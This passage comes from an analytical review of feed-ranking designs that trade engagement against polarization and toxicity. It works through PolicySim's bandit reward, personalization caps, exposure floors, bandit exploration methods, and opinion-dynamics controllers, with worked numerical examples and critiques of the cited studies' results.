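The choice of average can also make the limit much stricter than it sounds. In the earlier example, the 4% of replies that crossed viewpoints had an average toxicity of 0.25, and the average for all replies was 0.164. Suppose a platform uses that overall average as its limit and wants half of all replies to cross viewpoints. If the other replies stay at 0.16, the average for cross-viewpoint replies would have to fall from 0.25 to 0.167. A limit on the average toxicity of cross-viewpoint replies alone would allow the same increase in contact without requiring those replies to become less toxic.

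### The reward in PolicySim

PolicySim, the bandit trained on simulated users, has a multiplier. Huang and colleagues define its reward for showing one user's post to another as

reward = (|author's stance − reader's stance| / 2) × h × max(0, 1 − μτ), with μ = 4

Here h is a weight for the type of reaction, such as a like or a reply, and τ is the Perspective toxicity score of the reader's reaction. If the two users stand at +1 and −1, h is 1 and τ is 0.05, the reward is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The reward falls to 0.6 when τ is 0.10, and it is zero when τ is 0.25 or higher.

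Anyone reusing the formula should check the last factor, because machine-read copies of the paper show a comma between μ and τ where the two should be multiplied. With μ = 4, the factor would then be the largest of 0, −3 and τ, which is always τ, so the policy would receive a higher reward when reactions were more abusive. The product can safely be inferred, because Huang and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on toxic interactions and their results fit only the product. In one comparison, the average reward is 0.37 and the average toxicity is 0.039. With the comma, a reward that high would need a reaction weight above 9, but the paper keeps rewards between 0 and 1.

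The first factor rewards disagreement. If two users at +1 and −1 talk civilly and move to +0.5 and −0.5, the reward for the same exchange halves, and if they come to agree it falls to zero. A learner with a long horizon would therefore lose future reward by bringing people together. PolicySim's bandit doesn't account for future reward, so it can't plan to keep users apart, but it does favour pairs who are already far apart. A pair at +1 and −1 with a toxicity of 0.12 produces a reward of 0.52, while a pair at +0.5 and −0.5 with a toxicity of 0.02 produces 0.46, so the ranker picks the more hostile exchange. Designers could remove the incentive to preserve disagreement by computing the distance between the stances users held before training began.

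The toxicity term covers only the reader's reply to the recommended post. A rude post that gets a polite reply earns the full amount. The reward doesn't change if a third user sees the exchange and joins in with insults, or if the reader stays silent and later attacks the author's side in a separate post. The formula also doesn't limit total toxicity across the platform. A thousand replies with a toxicity of 0.20 earn 200 in total, while a hundred with a toxicity of 0.05 earn 80, so a policy that provokes more people can earn more even though its average reply is four times as toxic.

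The cut-off of 0.25 seems to suit mild simulated users, whose toxicity averaged 0.056 before the policy intervened, but it would be severe on a real platform. In Singh and colleagues' campaign data, the median Democratic reply to a Republican post (toxicity 0.263) would receive no reward, and the median Republican reply to a Democratic post (0.237) would keep 5% of its reward. Lowering μ to 2 would raise the cut-off to 0.5, and the median Democratic reply would then keep 47%.

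### Pareto fronts and what a weighted sum can miss

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The set of all such policies is the Pareto front, and choosing among them is a matter of values rather than engineering. A platform whose policy is not on the front can still improve on one goal without doing worse on any other.

Changing the weight in a penalty moves the solution along the front, but it can skip some points. A fourth post in the example, the middling post, draws replies from 30% of readers, with a toxicity of 0.20 per reply. It yields 0.30 replies and 0.06 toxicity per reader. The post is Pareto optimal, since the dull post gives less contact and the other two give more toxicity. But it beats the dull post only if λ is below 2, and the lively post only if λ is above 5, so the ranker won't choose it at any weight. On a graph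 of contact against toxicity, it lies in a dent below the straight line that joins the dull post to the lively one. With a hard toxicity limit of 0.06, the ranker does choose it if it has to show every reader the same post.

The dent no longer matters if the ranker can show different posts to different readers. Showing the lively post to 29% of readers and the dull post to the rest also gives a toxicity of 0.06, but with 0.41 replies per reader. Mixing fills every dent, and a feed that makes millions of choices a day can mix easily. The missed points matter more for decisions a platform makes once for everybody, such as whether to have a reply button.

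Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, trained a language model on a weighted sum and argue that their problem has no such dents. Their model rewrites news articles instead of ranking posts, but the conflict between its goals is similar. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive they were. On a sample of about 1,000 articles, these ratings had correlations of 0.65 and 0.72 with those of human readers. With topic held constant, articles rated one point higher for engagement were rated 1.07 points higher for polarization on average.

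They then trained two versions of Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta. The first learned only to make articles more engaging. The second gave equal weight to engagement and to low polarization. Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash scored the rewritten versions of 983 articles that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Training goal | Change in engagement | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
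| Equal weights | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The second version gave up 17% of the gain in engagement and avoided 54% of the rise in polarization. According to Cheng and colleagues, it did so by changing features of the text that strongly affect polarization but hardly affect engagement, such as provocative language. Its articles were still more divisive than the originals, which a weighted sum allows because a gain in engagement can offset a rise in polarization. To prevent any increase, an editor would have needed to cap polarization at the level of the original articles.

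Further reductions in polarization came with a larger loss of engagement per point. The researchers trained nine versions, with the weight on polarization running from 0.1 to 0.9. Across that range, the fitted trend shows polarization falling by about 0.6 points and engagement by 1.1, or nearly two points of engagement for each point of polarization. In the table, the loss is less than half a point of engagement per point of polarization. The two comparisons are not strictly alike, but they suggest that a system trained only for engagement can at first reduce polarization somewhat with little loss of engagement. The study measures engagement by a model's rating of a text, and the main scores don't include readers' clicks or reading time.

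### A cap on personalization

A platform can limit how different two people's feeds may be, instead of adding a polarization penalty to the objective. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the effects of such a limit. Its recommender is a bandit that chooses a category of content for each user at each step.

The obvious rule, which keeps each user's mix of content within some distance of the average mix, can place the whole burden on the minority. Suppose 70% of users want only left-leaning news and 30% want only right-leaning news, and no category's share in anyone's feed may differ from the average by more than 0.35. The solution with the highest reward gives the majority only left-leaning news and the minority a feed that is half left-leaning. The average is then 85% left-leaning, so the majority's feed differs from it by only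 0.15 and doesn't have to change.

Borgs and colleagues therefore propose a different rule, under which each user's chance of seeing any category must be at least g times the average chance across all users. At g = 0 personalization is unrestricted, and at g = 1 everyone gets the same mix. With g = 0.5 and the same population, the majority's feed becomes 15% right-leaning and the minority's 35% left-leaning. The burden per person is still greater for the minority, but both groups see mostly their own side's content and some of the other's. The rule doesn't force anyone to see content that nobody wants, because the average chance of seeing it is zero.

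The learner doesn't know in advance what each user likes. Borgs and colleagues prove that an algorithm that obeys the cap at every step falls behind the best capped policy by an amount that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as n√(kT) for n users, k categories and T steps. Per user and per step, the shortfall shrinks as √(k/T), so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better when g is at most one half. Because these results compare the learner with the best capped policy, they show that it can learn users' preferences under the cap, but not how much the cap itself reduces engagement.

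The researchers used film ratings from 58 users across 18 genres to estimate how much utility the cap loses, and they describe the loss as minor. Film ratings probably understate the loss, though. People rate films they have chosen to watch, so someone who hates romances will have rated few of them. Most people who prefer thrillers can also tolerate a romance, but political opponents may value each other's content far less.

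The paper also tests a softer version, in which a platform may exceed the cap but pays a tax proportional to the excess. When romance fans and thriller fans share the platform, a low tax leaves recommendations personalised because paying is worthwhile. Above a tax rate of roughly 0.4, the platform behaves as it would under the hard cap. A large enough penalty on the *excess* over a limit can therefore enforce that limit, unlike the penalty on all toxicity in the first example. Another version bases the tax on the content users have received, which an outside auditor could check without access to the ranker's internal probabilities.

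The cap has no term for toxicity. If 10% of what users see on average comes from groups that post abuse, a cap with g = 0.5 requires at least 5% of every user's feed to come from those groups. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot distinguish a minority from a troll group. A platform would have to filter out abuse before applying the cap, or combine the cap with a toxicity limit.

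### Exposure floors

De Pasquale and colleagues directly set a floor on the visibility of each viewpoint. They measure a viewpoint's visibility by adding up, for all its posts, the chance that the user looks at each post's position in the list. The ranker then maximises relevance while keeping every viewpoint at or above its floor.

Checking every possible order is impractical, since 20 posts have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. But if the ranker sets the probability that each post takes each position, instead of choosing a fixed order, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type that computers solve quickly. Every post must take one position and every position must hold one post, so the probabilities for each post add up to 1, as do those for each position. Relevance and exposure are both weighted sums of these probabilities. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that the ranker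 can match the program's solution exactly by drawing complete rankings at random with suitable weights.

In a simple example, a recommender ranks two posts in two positions. Every user looks at the top position and 40% look at the second. A post from the user's own side has a relevance of 0.9 and an opposing post has 0.3. With the user's own side on top, total relevance weighted by exposure is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.02, and the opposing post has an exposure of 0.4. With the order reversed, relevance is 0.66 and the opposing post's exposure is 1. If that post's average exposure must be at least 0.55, the best solution puts it on top in one visit out of four. Average relevance then falls to 0.93, a loss of 9%. The average exposure meets the minimum, but in three visits out of four the opposing post's exposure is only 0.4.

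The designer can also apply the floor over a longer period, which usually reduces the loss of engagement. An opposing post may suit Monday's readers better than Tuesday's, and a ranker with a weekly target can show it on the better day. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple controller that compares the exposure a viewpoint has received so far with what it should have received by now, and raises the scores of that viewpoint's posts in proportion to the gap. Suppose the target is 100 units of exposure over 1,000 visits. Halfway through, the viewpoint should have 50 but has 30. If each missing unit adds 0.01, an opposing post with a relevance of 0.50 now scores 0.70 and overtakes a friendly post at 0.65. The boost plays the same role as the adjustable λ in the toxicity limit, growing while the constraint is unmet and vanishing once the viewpoint catches up.

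A floor on exposure and a limit on toxicity can conflict, because exposure depends on the ranker while toxicity depends on how people respond. If the ranker can always find opposing posts, it can always meet the floor, but it can't be sure of also meeting the toxicity limit. A platform that wants both therefore has to decide in advance which one to relax when it can't meet both.

### Does a healthier feed have to cost engagement?

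If a policy already gets the most engagement possible over some period, adding a restriction can't raise engagement over that period and may lower it. But no real ranker is at that maximum, and the size of any loss depends on what users like.

The loss of reward from capping personalization depends heavily on that assumption. With a 70–30 split, g = 0.5 and users who get no value from the other side's content, the cap lowers total reward by 21%. If they value the other side's content 60% as much as their own side's, the loss is 8.4%. Engagement falls in De Pasquale and colleagues' random-diversity model because of the same kind of assumption.

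If disagreement attracts people, a platform could raise cross-viewpoint contact and engagement together, and would lose engagement only when it tried to keep the exchanges civil. In the three-post example, a ranker that maximized only replies would show everyone the inflammatory post and get 1.0 reply per reader, all of them across viewpoints. The toxicity limit of 0.05 reduces this to 0.36.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding engagement affects the content people choose. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news items about a single event, each labelled with its political leaning, from left to right. Participants clicked on one item and then said whether they would like or share it. People at the political extremes said yes about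 half the time, and those nearer the centre 30–40% of the time.

The researchers then let 1,534 new participants shape the rankings. In the neutral condition, every click added one point to an item's popularity, and everyone saw the same list. In the other condition, a like or share added another 100 points, and left, centre and right users each saw a separate list. A click from someone who likes or shares half the time therefore adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who does so 35% of the time. This gives users at the extremes about 1.4 times the influence over what the rest of their side sees.

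Clicks on extreme items from the participant's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. On the right-leaning list, extreme-right items moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist items moved down from 2.4 to 5.5. The gap between what left and right clicked on widened for three of the four topics, but not for gender policy. Each combination of topic and condition had only three separate runs, so the significance tests use clicks within runs, which are not fully independent.

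The human experiment changed the engagement reward and the personalization together. D'Ignazi and colleagues separated their effects only in simulation, where personalization had the larger effect on polarization. The experiment also can't show how much engagement a platform would lose by switching to the neutral ranking, because every participant had to click exactly once. It recorded what people chose to read and did not measure whether their opinions changed.

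A restriction can reduce engagement less over a longer horizon if it keeps people on the platform. De Pasquale and colleagues use an example to argue that fairness can improve performance over time. Two groups of 100 users each value Creator 1's posts at 0.9 per person. A third group of 10 values Creator 2's posts at 0.9 and Creator 1's at only 0.2. Nobody much likes Creator 3. Creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of recommendations. If everyone is recommended their favourite creator, total value is 189, but Creator 2 gets under 5% of recommendations and leaves, which lowers the small group's value from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

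A floor of 12% for every creator makes each of them 88% likely to stay. This keeps the small group but lowers total value. The floor loses about 30 points of value per round, mostly because 25 users have to see Creator 3, while keeping Creator 2 preserves at most 10 × 0.7 = 7. The researchers also consider a floor that scales with how much users want a creator's posts. This floor can keep Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3, and it loses about 8 points, slightly more than the 7 it can preserve. With 20 people in the small group, it would lose about 4 and could preserve 14. In this model, then, a long horizon makes diversity worthwhile only if it keeps enough people and the rule doesn't also force unwanted content on everyone else.

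Simulations of overuse also suggest that the conflict can be weaker than it looks. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) paired a recommender rewarded when users accept content with one rewarded when they avoid it. When each recommender learned only from its own feedback, many simulated users eventually left the platform. When both learned from every interaction, addiction-like behaviour fell and, according to the researchers, engagement did not suffer. Their short paper gives no effect sizes, and the model contains no political content.

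Political diversity is harder to justify by retention alone. A floor that scales with demand protects a niche creator whom some users love, but it gives almost no exposure to a creator few people want. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this unpopular creator may be the only source of a particular viewpoint. A platform that wants its users to see that viewpoint would need the plain exposure floor, which loses 30 points in their example.

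## A bandit trained on simulated users: PolicySim

PolicySim, which Huang and colleagues presented at a web research conference in April 2026, uses a ranking rule that learns, whereas most simulations of alternative feeds test a fixed one. A contextual bandit chooses posts for a small network of simulated users and adjusts its choices based on their reactions. It receives the reward described above for contact between people who disagree, and that reward falls to zero as the reply becomes abusive.

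### One round of the simulation

Each simulated user, or agent, is based on a real Twitter account. A language model uses the account's posts and metadata to write a short profile of the person's likely identity, interests, posting style and interaction habits. In every round, the agent's prompt contains this profile, the topic under discussion, the latest news, some of the agent's memories and a recommended post.

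In each round, the agent answers with a list of one or more actions, such as reposting a message and then following its author. It can write a post, repost, reply, like, dislike or do nothing. It can also follow or unfollow the author, so the network changes as the simulation runs.

To build the agent's memory, the language model condenses each message into a short note, which the software stores with its date. When a new message arrives, the software draws some of the old notes and the model summarises them for the agent. The chance of drawing a note is proportional to its similarity to the new message times e^(−age), with age counted in rounds. A note from three rounds ago therefore has to be about 20 times as similar as a fresh one to have the same chance, so agents are unlikely to stay hostile over old messages.

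A language model then labels the agent's stance from everything the agent has done so far, and the software smooths the label as described earlier.

Finally, the recommender receives its reward. Suppose it showed a post by an author at +0.8 to a reader at −0.6, and the reader wrote a reply with a toxicity of 0.04. If a reply has full weight, the reward is 0.7 × 0.84, or about 0.59. In the published procedure, the recommender ranks the next posts before it learns from the latest rewards, so a reaction affects the feed one round late.

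Huang and colleagues used both written instructions and training on real behaviour to make the agents act like Twitter users. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in two stages. The model first learned to reproduce what a given user did in response to a given event, and then to prefer the user's real response to three of its own that differed in wording or in the kind of action. It chose the same kind of action as the real user 61% of the time before training, 54% after the first stage and 66% after both, compared with 36% for random choice. The final result is some evidence of realistic behaviour, though it doesn't establish that the agents change their minds as people do.

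### How the learner chooses a post

The bandit chooses among pairs of one user and one post. The dataset's 924 users and 20,061 tweets would make about 18.5 million pairs, too many to score in every round. The software therefore samples users and posts, giving priority to posts it has not yet recommended, and scores every pair in the sample.

To score a pair, the learner needs a numerical description of it. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. PolicySim computes one for the user's profile and recent memories, then mixes it with those of the user's neighbours in the network:

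new description = γ × own description + (1 − γ) × average of the neighbours' descriptions

Suppose one of the numbers reflects interest in religion. The user has 0.2, two neighbours have 0.6 and 1.0 (an average of 0.8), and γ is 0.5. The user's new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. This mixing is meant to capture what people's contacts reveal about them that their own posts leave out. Huang and colleagues mix once, so each user's description includes information from direct neighbours only. The software then attaches the post's embedding.

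The mixing can't have done much at the start, because the dataset's 924 users have only 302 links. Those links connect at most 604 people, so at least 320 users begin with no neighbours. Agents can add links by following each other, but Huang and colleagues did not test the learner without the mixing, so its contribution is unknown.

Two small neural networks then score the pair. The reward network predicts the reward the pair would earn, and the error network predicts how far off that prediction will be and in which direction. The recommender adds the two outputs and recommends the pairs with the highest sums.

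Both networks learn from the same reaction. If the reward network predicted 0.45 for the exchange above and the reward was 0.59, training moves its prediction for such pairs towards 0.59. The error network's target is the difference, +0.14.

The error network's input is the gradient of the reward network's prediction for a pair, not the description of the pair itself. The gradient lists how much a slight change in each of the reward network's adjustable weights would change the prediction. Training on one pair also shifts the predictions for pairs with similar gradients, so it has hardly changed the prediction for a pair whose gradient is unlike any seen before. The gradient thus contains information about both the pair and what the reward network has already learned, and both help to predict that network's mistakes.

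### Why predicting errors leads to exploration

A recommender that always picked the pair with the highest predicted reward might never correct its early mistakes, like the rankers without exploration described earlier. Bandit methods differ mainly in how they avoid this problem, and the results below compare three of them.

*Epsilon-greedy*, the simplest exploration method, picks a random option with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the option with the highest prediction. *UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each prediction that grows with the learner's uncertainty, so rarely tried options get a large bonus that shrinks as evidence comes in. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), a neural network makes the predictions and the bonus is computed from the same network. PolicySim takes its pair of networks from *EE-Net* (Ban, Yan and colleagues,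 2021), which replaced the computed bonus with a learned one.

Suppose the learner can show a reader one of two opposing posts. Post A is a familiar kind of post with a predicted reward of 0.50, and post B is a less familiar kind with a predicted reward of 0.40. With ε at 0.1, epsilon-greedy shows A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, however promising B may be. If UCB adds a bonus of 0.05 to A and 0.20 to B, it shows B, which now scores 0.60 to A's 0.55.

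EE-Net's choice depends on how earlier posts with gradients similar to B's performed. If they did better than the reward network had predicted, the error network may add 0.15 to B's score. B then beats A by 0.55 to 0.50, assuming A's correction is near zero. This is exploration because the learner shows a post with a lower estimated reward. Once it has shown several such posts, the reward network's estimate rises to the right level, and the errors and the boost shrink.

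If the earlier posts did worse than predicted, the error network may instead subtract 0.10 and leave B at 0.30. Ban, Yan and colleagues (2023) call this downward exploration in *Neural Exploitation and Exploration of Contextual Bandits*, and point out that UCB can't do it because its bonus is always positive. The difference could matter a great deal on a political feed, because UCB has to try an unfamiliar pairing of people before it can learn that they insult each other, while an error network may be able to predict the bad result from similar pairings.

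The learned bonus may also fail to make the learner try unfamiliar options, which epsilon-greedy and UCB will both eventually do. The error network is trained only on the reward network's mistakes about options the learner has shown. If the reward network has been accurate on those, the error network will output roughly zero, even for a kind of post the learner has never shown. In their own experiments, Ban and colleagues reduced this risk by training the error network to predict a small gain from the unchosen options when the chosen one earned nothing.

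Ban and colleagues prove that the total reward EE-Net misses, compared with always making the best choice, grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. But the proof requires very wide networks and options drawn from a fixed distribution. PolicySim's networks have one hidden layer of 64 units, and its users change their opinions, memories and contacts in response to what the learner shows them. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to PolicySim, and the evidence for its learner has to come from the experiments.

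### More contact, with milder replies

Huang and colleagues took their users from TwiBot-20, a collection of Twitter accounts from the summer of 2020, keeping only politically active human accounts. The topic was anti-abortion legislation, and a positive stance means support for it. They fed ten news items into the simulation in date order, all from late June 2022, just after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion.

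The main results are these:

| Policy | Cross-stance share of interactions | Toxicity | Mean stance | Stance spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.04 | 0.0556 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.14 | 0.0426 | 0.184 | 0.42 |
| UCB | 0.50 | 0.0628 | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| PolicySim | 0.56 | 0.0386 | 0.376 | 0.48 |

PolicySim did best on the two measures that its reward targets. The share of interactions that were across stances rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell by 31%. The 56% is high, since users split evenly between two sides and reacting to posts at random would have only half their interactions with the other side.

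UCB came close to PolicySim on contact, at 50%, but raised toxicity by 13%, possibly because a learner with only positive bonuses has to try many hostile pairings. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They write that both baselines brought opponents together less precisely, often causing conflict and "thereby increasing toxicity", but their table supports this only for UCB. Epsilon-greedy lowered toxicity by 23%, to within 0.004 of PolicySim's level, but produced little contact.

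It is hard to know how reliable these differences are, because the table has no measure of variation between runs. Huang and colleagues averaged the tests of individual agents over five runs and gave standard deviations, but they did neither for this table. The gap in contact between 0.14 and 0.56 is probably too large to be chance. The gaps between 0.50 and 0.56, and between toxicity scores of 0.0426 and 0.0386, might not appear in a second run. Ban and colleagues, by comparison, averaged ten runs and searched for the best setting of each rival method. Huang and colleagues do not give the value of ε or the size of the UCB bonus, so a better-tuned baseline might have done better.

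The toxicity figure is an average for the whole platform, so it doesn't show whether replies *between opponents* became milder. But if 56% of interactions cross stances and the average over all interactions is 0.0386, the average for cross-stance interactions can't exceed 0.0386/0.56, or 0.069, even if every other interaction scored zero. That is very mild compared with Singh and colleagues' data from the 2024 US campaign, where the median reply even to a member of one's own party scored about 0.16. The experiment compares polite conversations with slightly more polite ones, so it provides little evidence about how the policy would handle real hostility.

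Huang and colleagues also wanted to preserve engagement, and their reward includes a weight for the type of reaction. But the table doesn't report engagement, so a platform couldn't tell from it whether people used the feed as much as before. It also omits the raw counts behind the 56%, so part of the rise may come from fewer exchanges between allies.

The definition of contact is also unclear. Huang and colleagues set out to encourage interaction between users with opposing stances, but they report the share of cross-stance interactions without saying whether it includes a supporter's reply to a neutral user. Such a reply receives half the reward of one between opposite extremes. If the reported share includes these replies, some of the new contact may be between people who don't oppose each other.

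### What happened to opinions

Huang and colleagues write that the "reduced standard deviation of stance scores" shows greater diversity of viewpoints, but in the table the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.47 without treatment to 0.48 with PolicySim. In another copy of the conference paper and on the first author's project page, the untreated figure is 0.37. If that is correct, PolicySim increased the standard deviation by 30%.

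The reasoning would be odd even if the spread had fallen, because users whose stances are closer together have less diverse views. In an earlier experiment on the same topic, Huang and colleagues described a growing spread as polarization. The spread grew more when an ordinary recommender was running, which they attributed to the recommender showing people more of what they already believed.

UCB, the baseline that made replies more toxic, also reduced polarization the most as measured by standard deviation. It lowered the standard deviation to 0.34 and left the mean near zero. The size of the reduction depends on the disputed number, since 0.34 is well below 0.47 but only slightly below 0.37. Epsilon-greedy's standard deviation of 0.42 is a reduction from 0.47 but an increase from 0.37.

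Mean stance changed most under PolicySim, rising from 0.014 to 0.376, so the simulated population ended up considerably more favourable to anti-abortion laws than it would have been without the policy. The shift can't have come from one round of odd labels, because each new label counts for only a fifth of the score. Even if the language model had labelled every user +1, the mean would have needed three rounds to get from zero past 0.376.

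The table doesn't give the size of each camp, but simple assumptions allow an estimate. If scores followed a bell curve, the share of users below zero would have dropped from 49% to 22%. If every user scored exactly −1, 0 or +1, the published mean and spread would imply that opponents of the laws fell from about 10% of users to none, while supporters rose from 12% to 37%. Neither assumption is quite right, because smoothing produces scores in between, but both suggest that one side shrank considerably.

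The reward favours neither side because its formula uses only the distance between author and reader. The policy could still have drifted if posts by supporters of the laws happened to draw milder replies, since showing those posts would have earned more reward and readers might have moved towards what they saw. Another possibility is a bias in the language model. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024), in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, found that their simulated users struggled to write anything unsupportive of the topic, which made the population look too favourable. But the untreated users in PolicySim stayed near zero, so such a bias could explain the shift only if it interacted with the policy. Chance is a third possibility, and the comparison with another simulator gives some reason to take it seriously.

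### The comparison with HiSim

PolicySim follows much of the design of HiSim, a simulator that Mou and colleagues built to study protest movements on Twitter. In HiSim, language models play only the most active and influential users, 300 out of 1,000 in the original experiments. HiSim represents each of the other 700 by a single number, the user's attitude, which a formula updates in response to the messages the user receives. Under the relative agreement formula, a message has more influence the closer it is to the reader's view. The Lorenz formula adds, among other things, the credibility of the source and a tendency for people to become more convinced of what they already think. HiSim's users see recent posts by the accounts they follow, with no learned recommender.

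Huang and colleagues connected HiSim to their own software and ran each system for ten rounds, five times over. They reported stances on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted back to the scale from −1 to +1, the results for the users played by language models are:

| System | Average reward | Toxicity | Mean stance | Stance spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicySim | 0.366 | 0.039 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| HiSim, relative agreement | 0.160 | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
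| HiSim, Lorenz | 0.172 | 0.047 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Here Huang and colleagues count PolicySim's wider spread as a success because it preserves a diversity of opinion that HiSim loses. Preserving diversity is a defensible aim, but this interpretation conflicts with their account of the earlier experiment, where they treated a growing spread as polarization. If a change in either direction can count as an improvement, PolicySim can't fail the test. A spread of 0.63 is also consistent with two hostile camps.

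The wider spread of stances in PolicySim could account for its entire reward advantage over HiSim, with no contribution from better matching of posts to readers. The reward is proportional to the distance between the author's and reader's stances, and stances in PolicySim are about 2.6 times as spread out as those of HiSim's language-model users. If both systems paired these users at random and reactions were the same, PolicySim's average reward would be about 2.6 times as high. The actual ratio is between 2.1 and 2.3.

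The two systems also have different agents. PolicySim's are all language models, were specially trained, and can change whom they follow. Any of these differences could affect how opinions spread or the tone of replies. Isolating the policy's effect requires running the same agents on the same network with and without the learned recommender, as the experiment in the previous table did.

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why formula-driven users end up alike. If every user repeatedly adopts the average belief of their neighbours in a connected network, all beliefs converge to the same value. The theorem doesn't describe this comparison well, because HiSim's formulas are not simple averages and the sampled Twitter network isn't connected. The network has 302 links, and connecting its 924 users would take at least 923.

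PolicySim's own mean stance may be the most useful result in the HiSim comparison. It was 0.01, compared with 0.376 in the main experiment. Toxicity was almost identical in the two experiments, at 0.039, so the policy seems to have worked in much the same way in both. If the settings were also the same, the drift towards one side must vary greatly from run to run.

This could happen if the policy pushes the population to one side in every run, but not always the same side. Suppose about half the runs ended with a mean of +0.376 and half with −0.376, each with a spread of 0.48. Pooling all the users would give a mean near zero and a spread of 0.61, close to the reported 0.63. This is only a conjecture, since five runs can't split evenly and the paper contains no results for single runs. Those results would settle the question, and they would matter to anyone considering such a policy, because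 a recommender that pushes a population towards an unpredictable side of a dispute is arguably no safer than one with a known bias.

### Whether learning was necessary

Mou and colleagues had already tried to break up echo chambers with fixed rules in a HiSim simulation of the #MeToo movement. They measured how similar users' posts were to the posts they read, and scored toxicity with Perspective.

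| Fixed rule | Similarity of posts read and written | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Show opposing opinions | 0.855 | 0.143 |
| Show neutral opinions | 0.858 | 0.130 |
| Encourage debate under public hashtags | 0.896 | 0.116 |

Showing people opposing opinions produced the least uniform feeds and the most toxic conversation. In PolicySim, UCB similarly produced much more contact between opponents and somewhat more abuse. PolicySim's bandit avoided this trade-off, which suggests that it matters which opponents a recommender brings together, at least among simulated users.

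A fixed rule may also be able to make that choice. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg and colleagues tested a bridging rule, which highlights posts liked by people with opposing politics. It led to more constructive and less toxic conversation across the political divide than the two other feeds in their simulation. Huang and colleagues cite this work but compare their policy only with other learners, no treatment, and HiSim. Running a bridging rule on PolicySim's agents would show whether the bandit improves on a simple rule that needs no training.

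PolicySim therefore avoided raising toxicity, in simulation and on average across the platform, but it did not reduce polarization by the study's own measure. It also greatly increased the share of interactions between people with different stances, which may be valuable in itself. The study did not measure whether the two sides came to dislike each other less.

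## Controllers built on equations of opinion change

PolicySim's bandit learns by trial and error, without any proof of where users' opinions will end up. Control engineers start with equations for how opinions change, treat the feed as an input to those equations, and derive a rule for setting it, called a controller. Like the bandit, a controller is a policy, but its designers can sometimes prove in advance that opinions will settle down under it.

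### Two users and a feed

Most of these controllers use the Friedkin–Johnsen model from 1990. In the one-user loop described earlier, a person's opinion moves towards whatever the feed shows. The original Friedkin–Johnsen model has no feed, and people influence each other instead. Each person has a fixed inner opinion and expresses a weighted average of that opinion and what their neighbours expressed one step before.

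Suppose Ann's inner opinion on a new law is 0.9 and Ben's is −0.6, and each gives equal weight to their own inner opinion and to the other person:

Ann's next opinion = 0.5 × Ben's opinion + 0.5 × 0.9

Ben's next opinion = 0.5 × Ann's opinion + 0.5 × (−0.6)

Wherever the two start, they settle at 0.4 and −0.1, and the distance from this resting point halves at every step. The gap between them narrows from 1.5 to 0.5. It would close completely under the pure averaging described earlier, but here their inner opinions keep them apart.

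To add a recommender, let each person give a weight of 0.2 to the stance of their feed and only 0.3 to their inner opinion. If both feeds are neutral, Ann settles at 0.24 and Ben at −0.06. If each feed shows the extreme of its reader's side, they settle at 0.37 and −0.19, and the gap between them is 0.57 instead of 0.30. Each feed also affects the other person. Raising the stance of Ann's feed by 0.3, with Ben's feed unchanged, raises her resting opinion by 0.08 and his by 0.04.

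For any number of users, the same model is

next x = (I − F − B)Ax + Fr + Bb

Here x lists the expressed opinions, r the stances of the feeds and b the inner opinions. Each row of the matrix A holds the shares of attention that one user gives to the others, F and B hold the weights on the feed and on the inner opinion, and I is the identity matrix. If the feeds stay fixed and everyone gives some weight to the feed or to their inner opinion, the opinions converge to the same equilibrium from any starting values.

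### Planning with equations

Unlike a bandit, a controller requires its designer to commit to a theory, at least in outline, of why a post earns a reward. The designer can then calculate a feed's long-run effects before showing it to anyone. The resulting proofs are about the theory's equations, and they apply to real people only if those equations describe people well.

The benefit of planning ahead also depends on the objective. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) adds a recommender to the Friedkin–Johnsen model and compares a controller that doesn't use the model's equations with one that uses them to plan ahead. Both controllers maximise engagement, and in one numerical example the planning controller can cause drastic shifts in opinion.

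A common assumption about clicks shows why planning could have this effect. It sets the probability that a user with opinion x clicks on a post with stance r at ½ + ½xr. A user at 0.2 then clicks on 60% of posts at +1, and a user at 0.9 clicks on 95%. A controller that maximises future clicks therefore gains by moving the first user's opinion toward the second's.

### A controller that runs on clicks

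Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, add a penalty for polarization. Their controller minimises

cost = −(expected clicks) + w × (polarization)

In the simulations, a user adds nothing to the polarization measure while their opinion is between −0.5 and +0.5. Outside that range, the user adds the squared distance to the nearer end, so an opinion of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. This measure can miss a divided population, since it is zero when half the users are at −0.5 and half are at +0.5.

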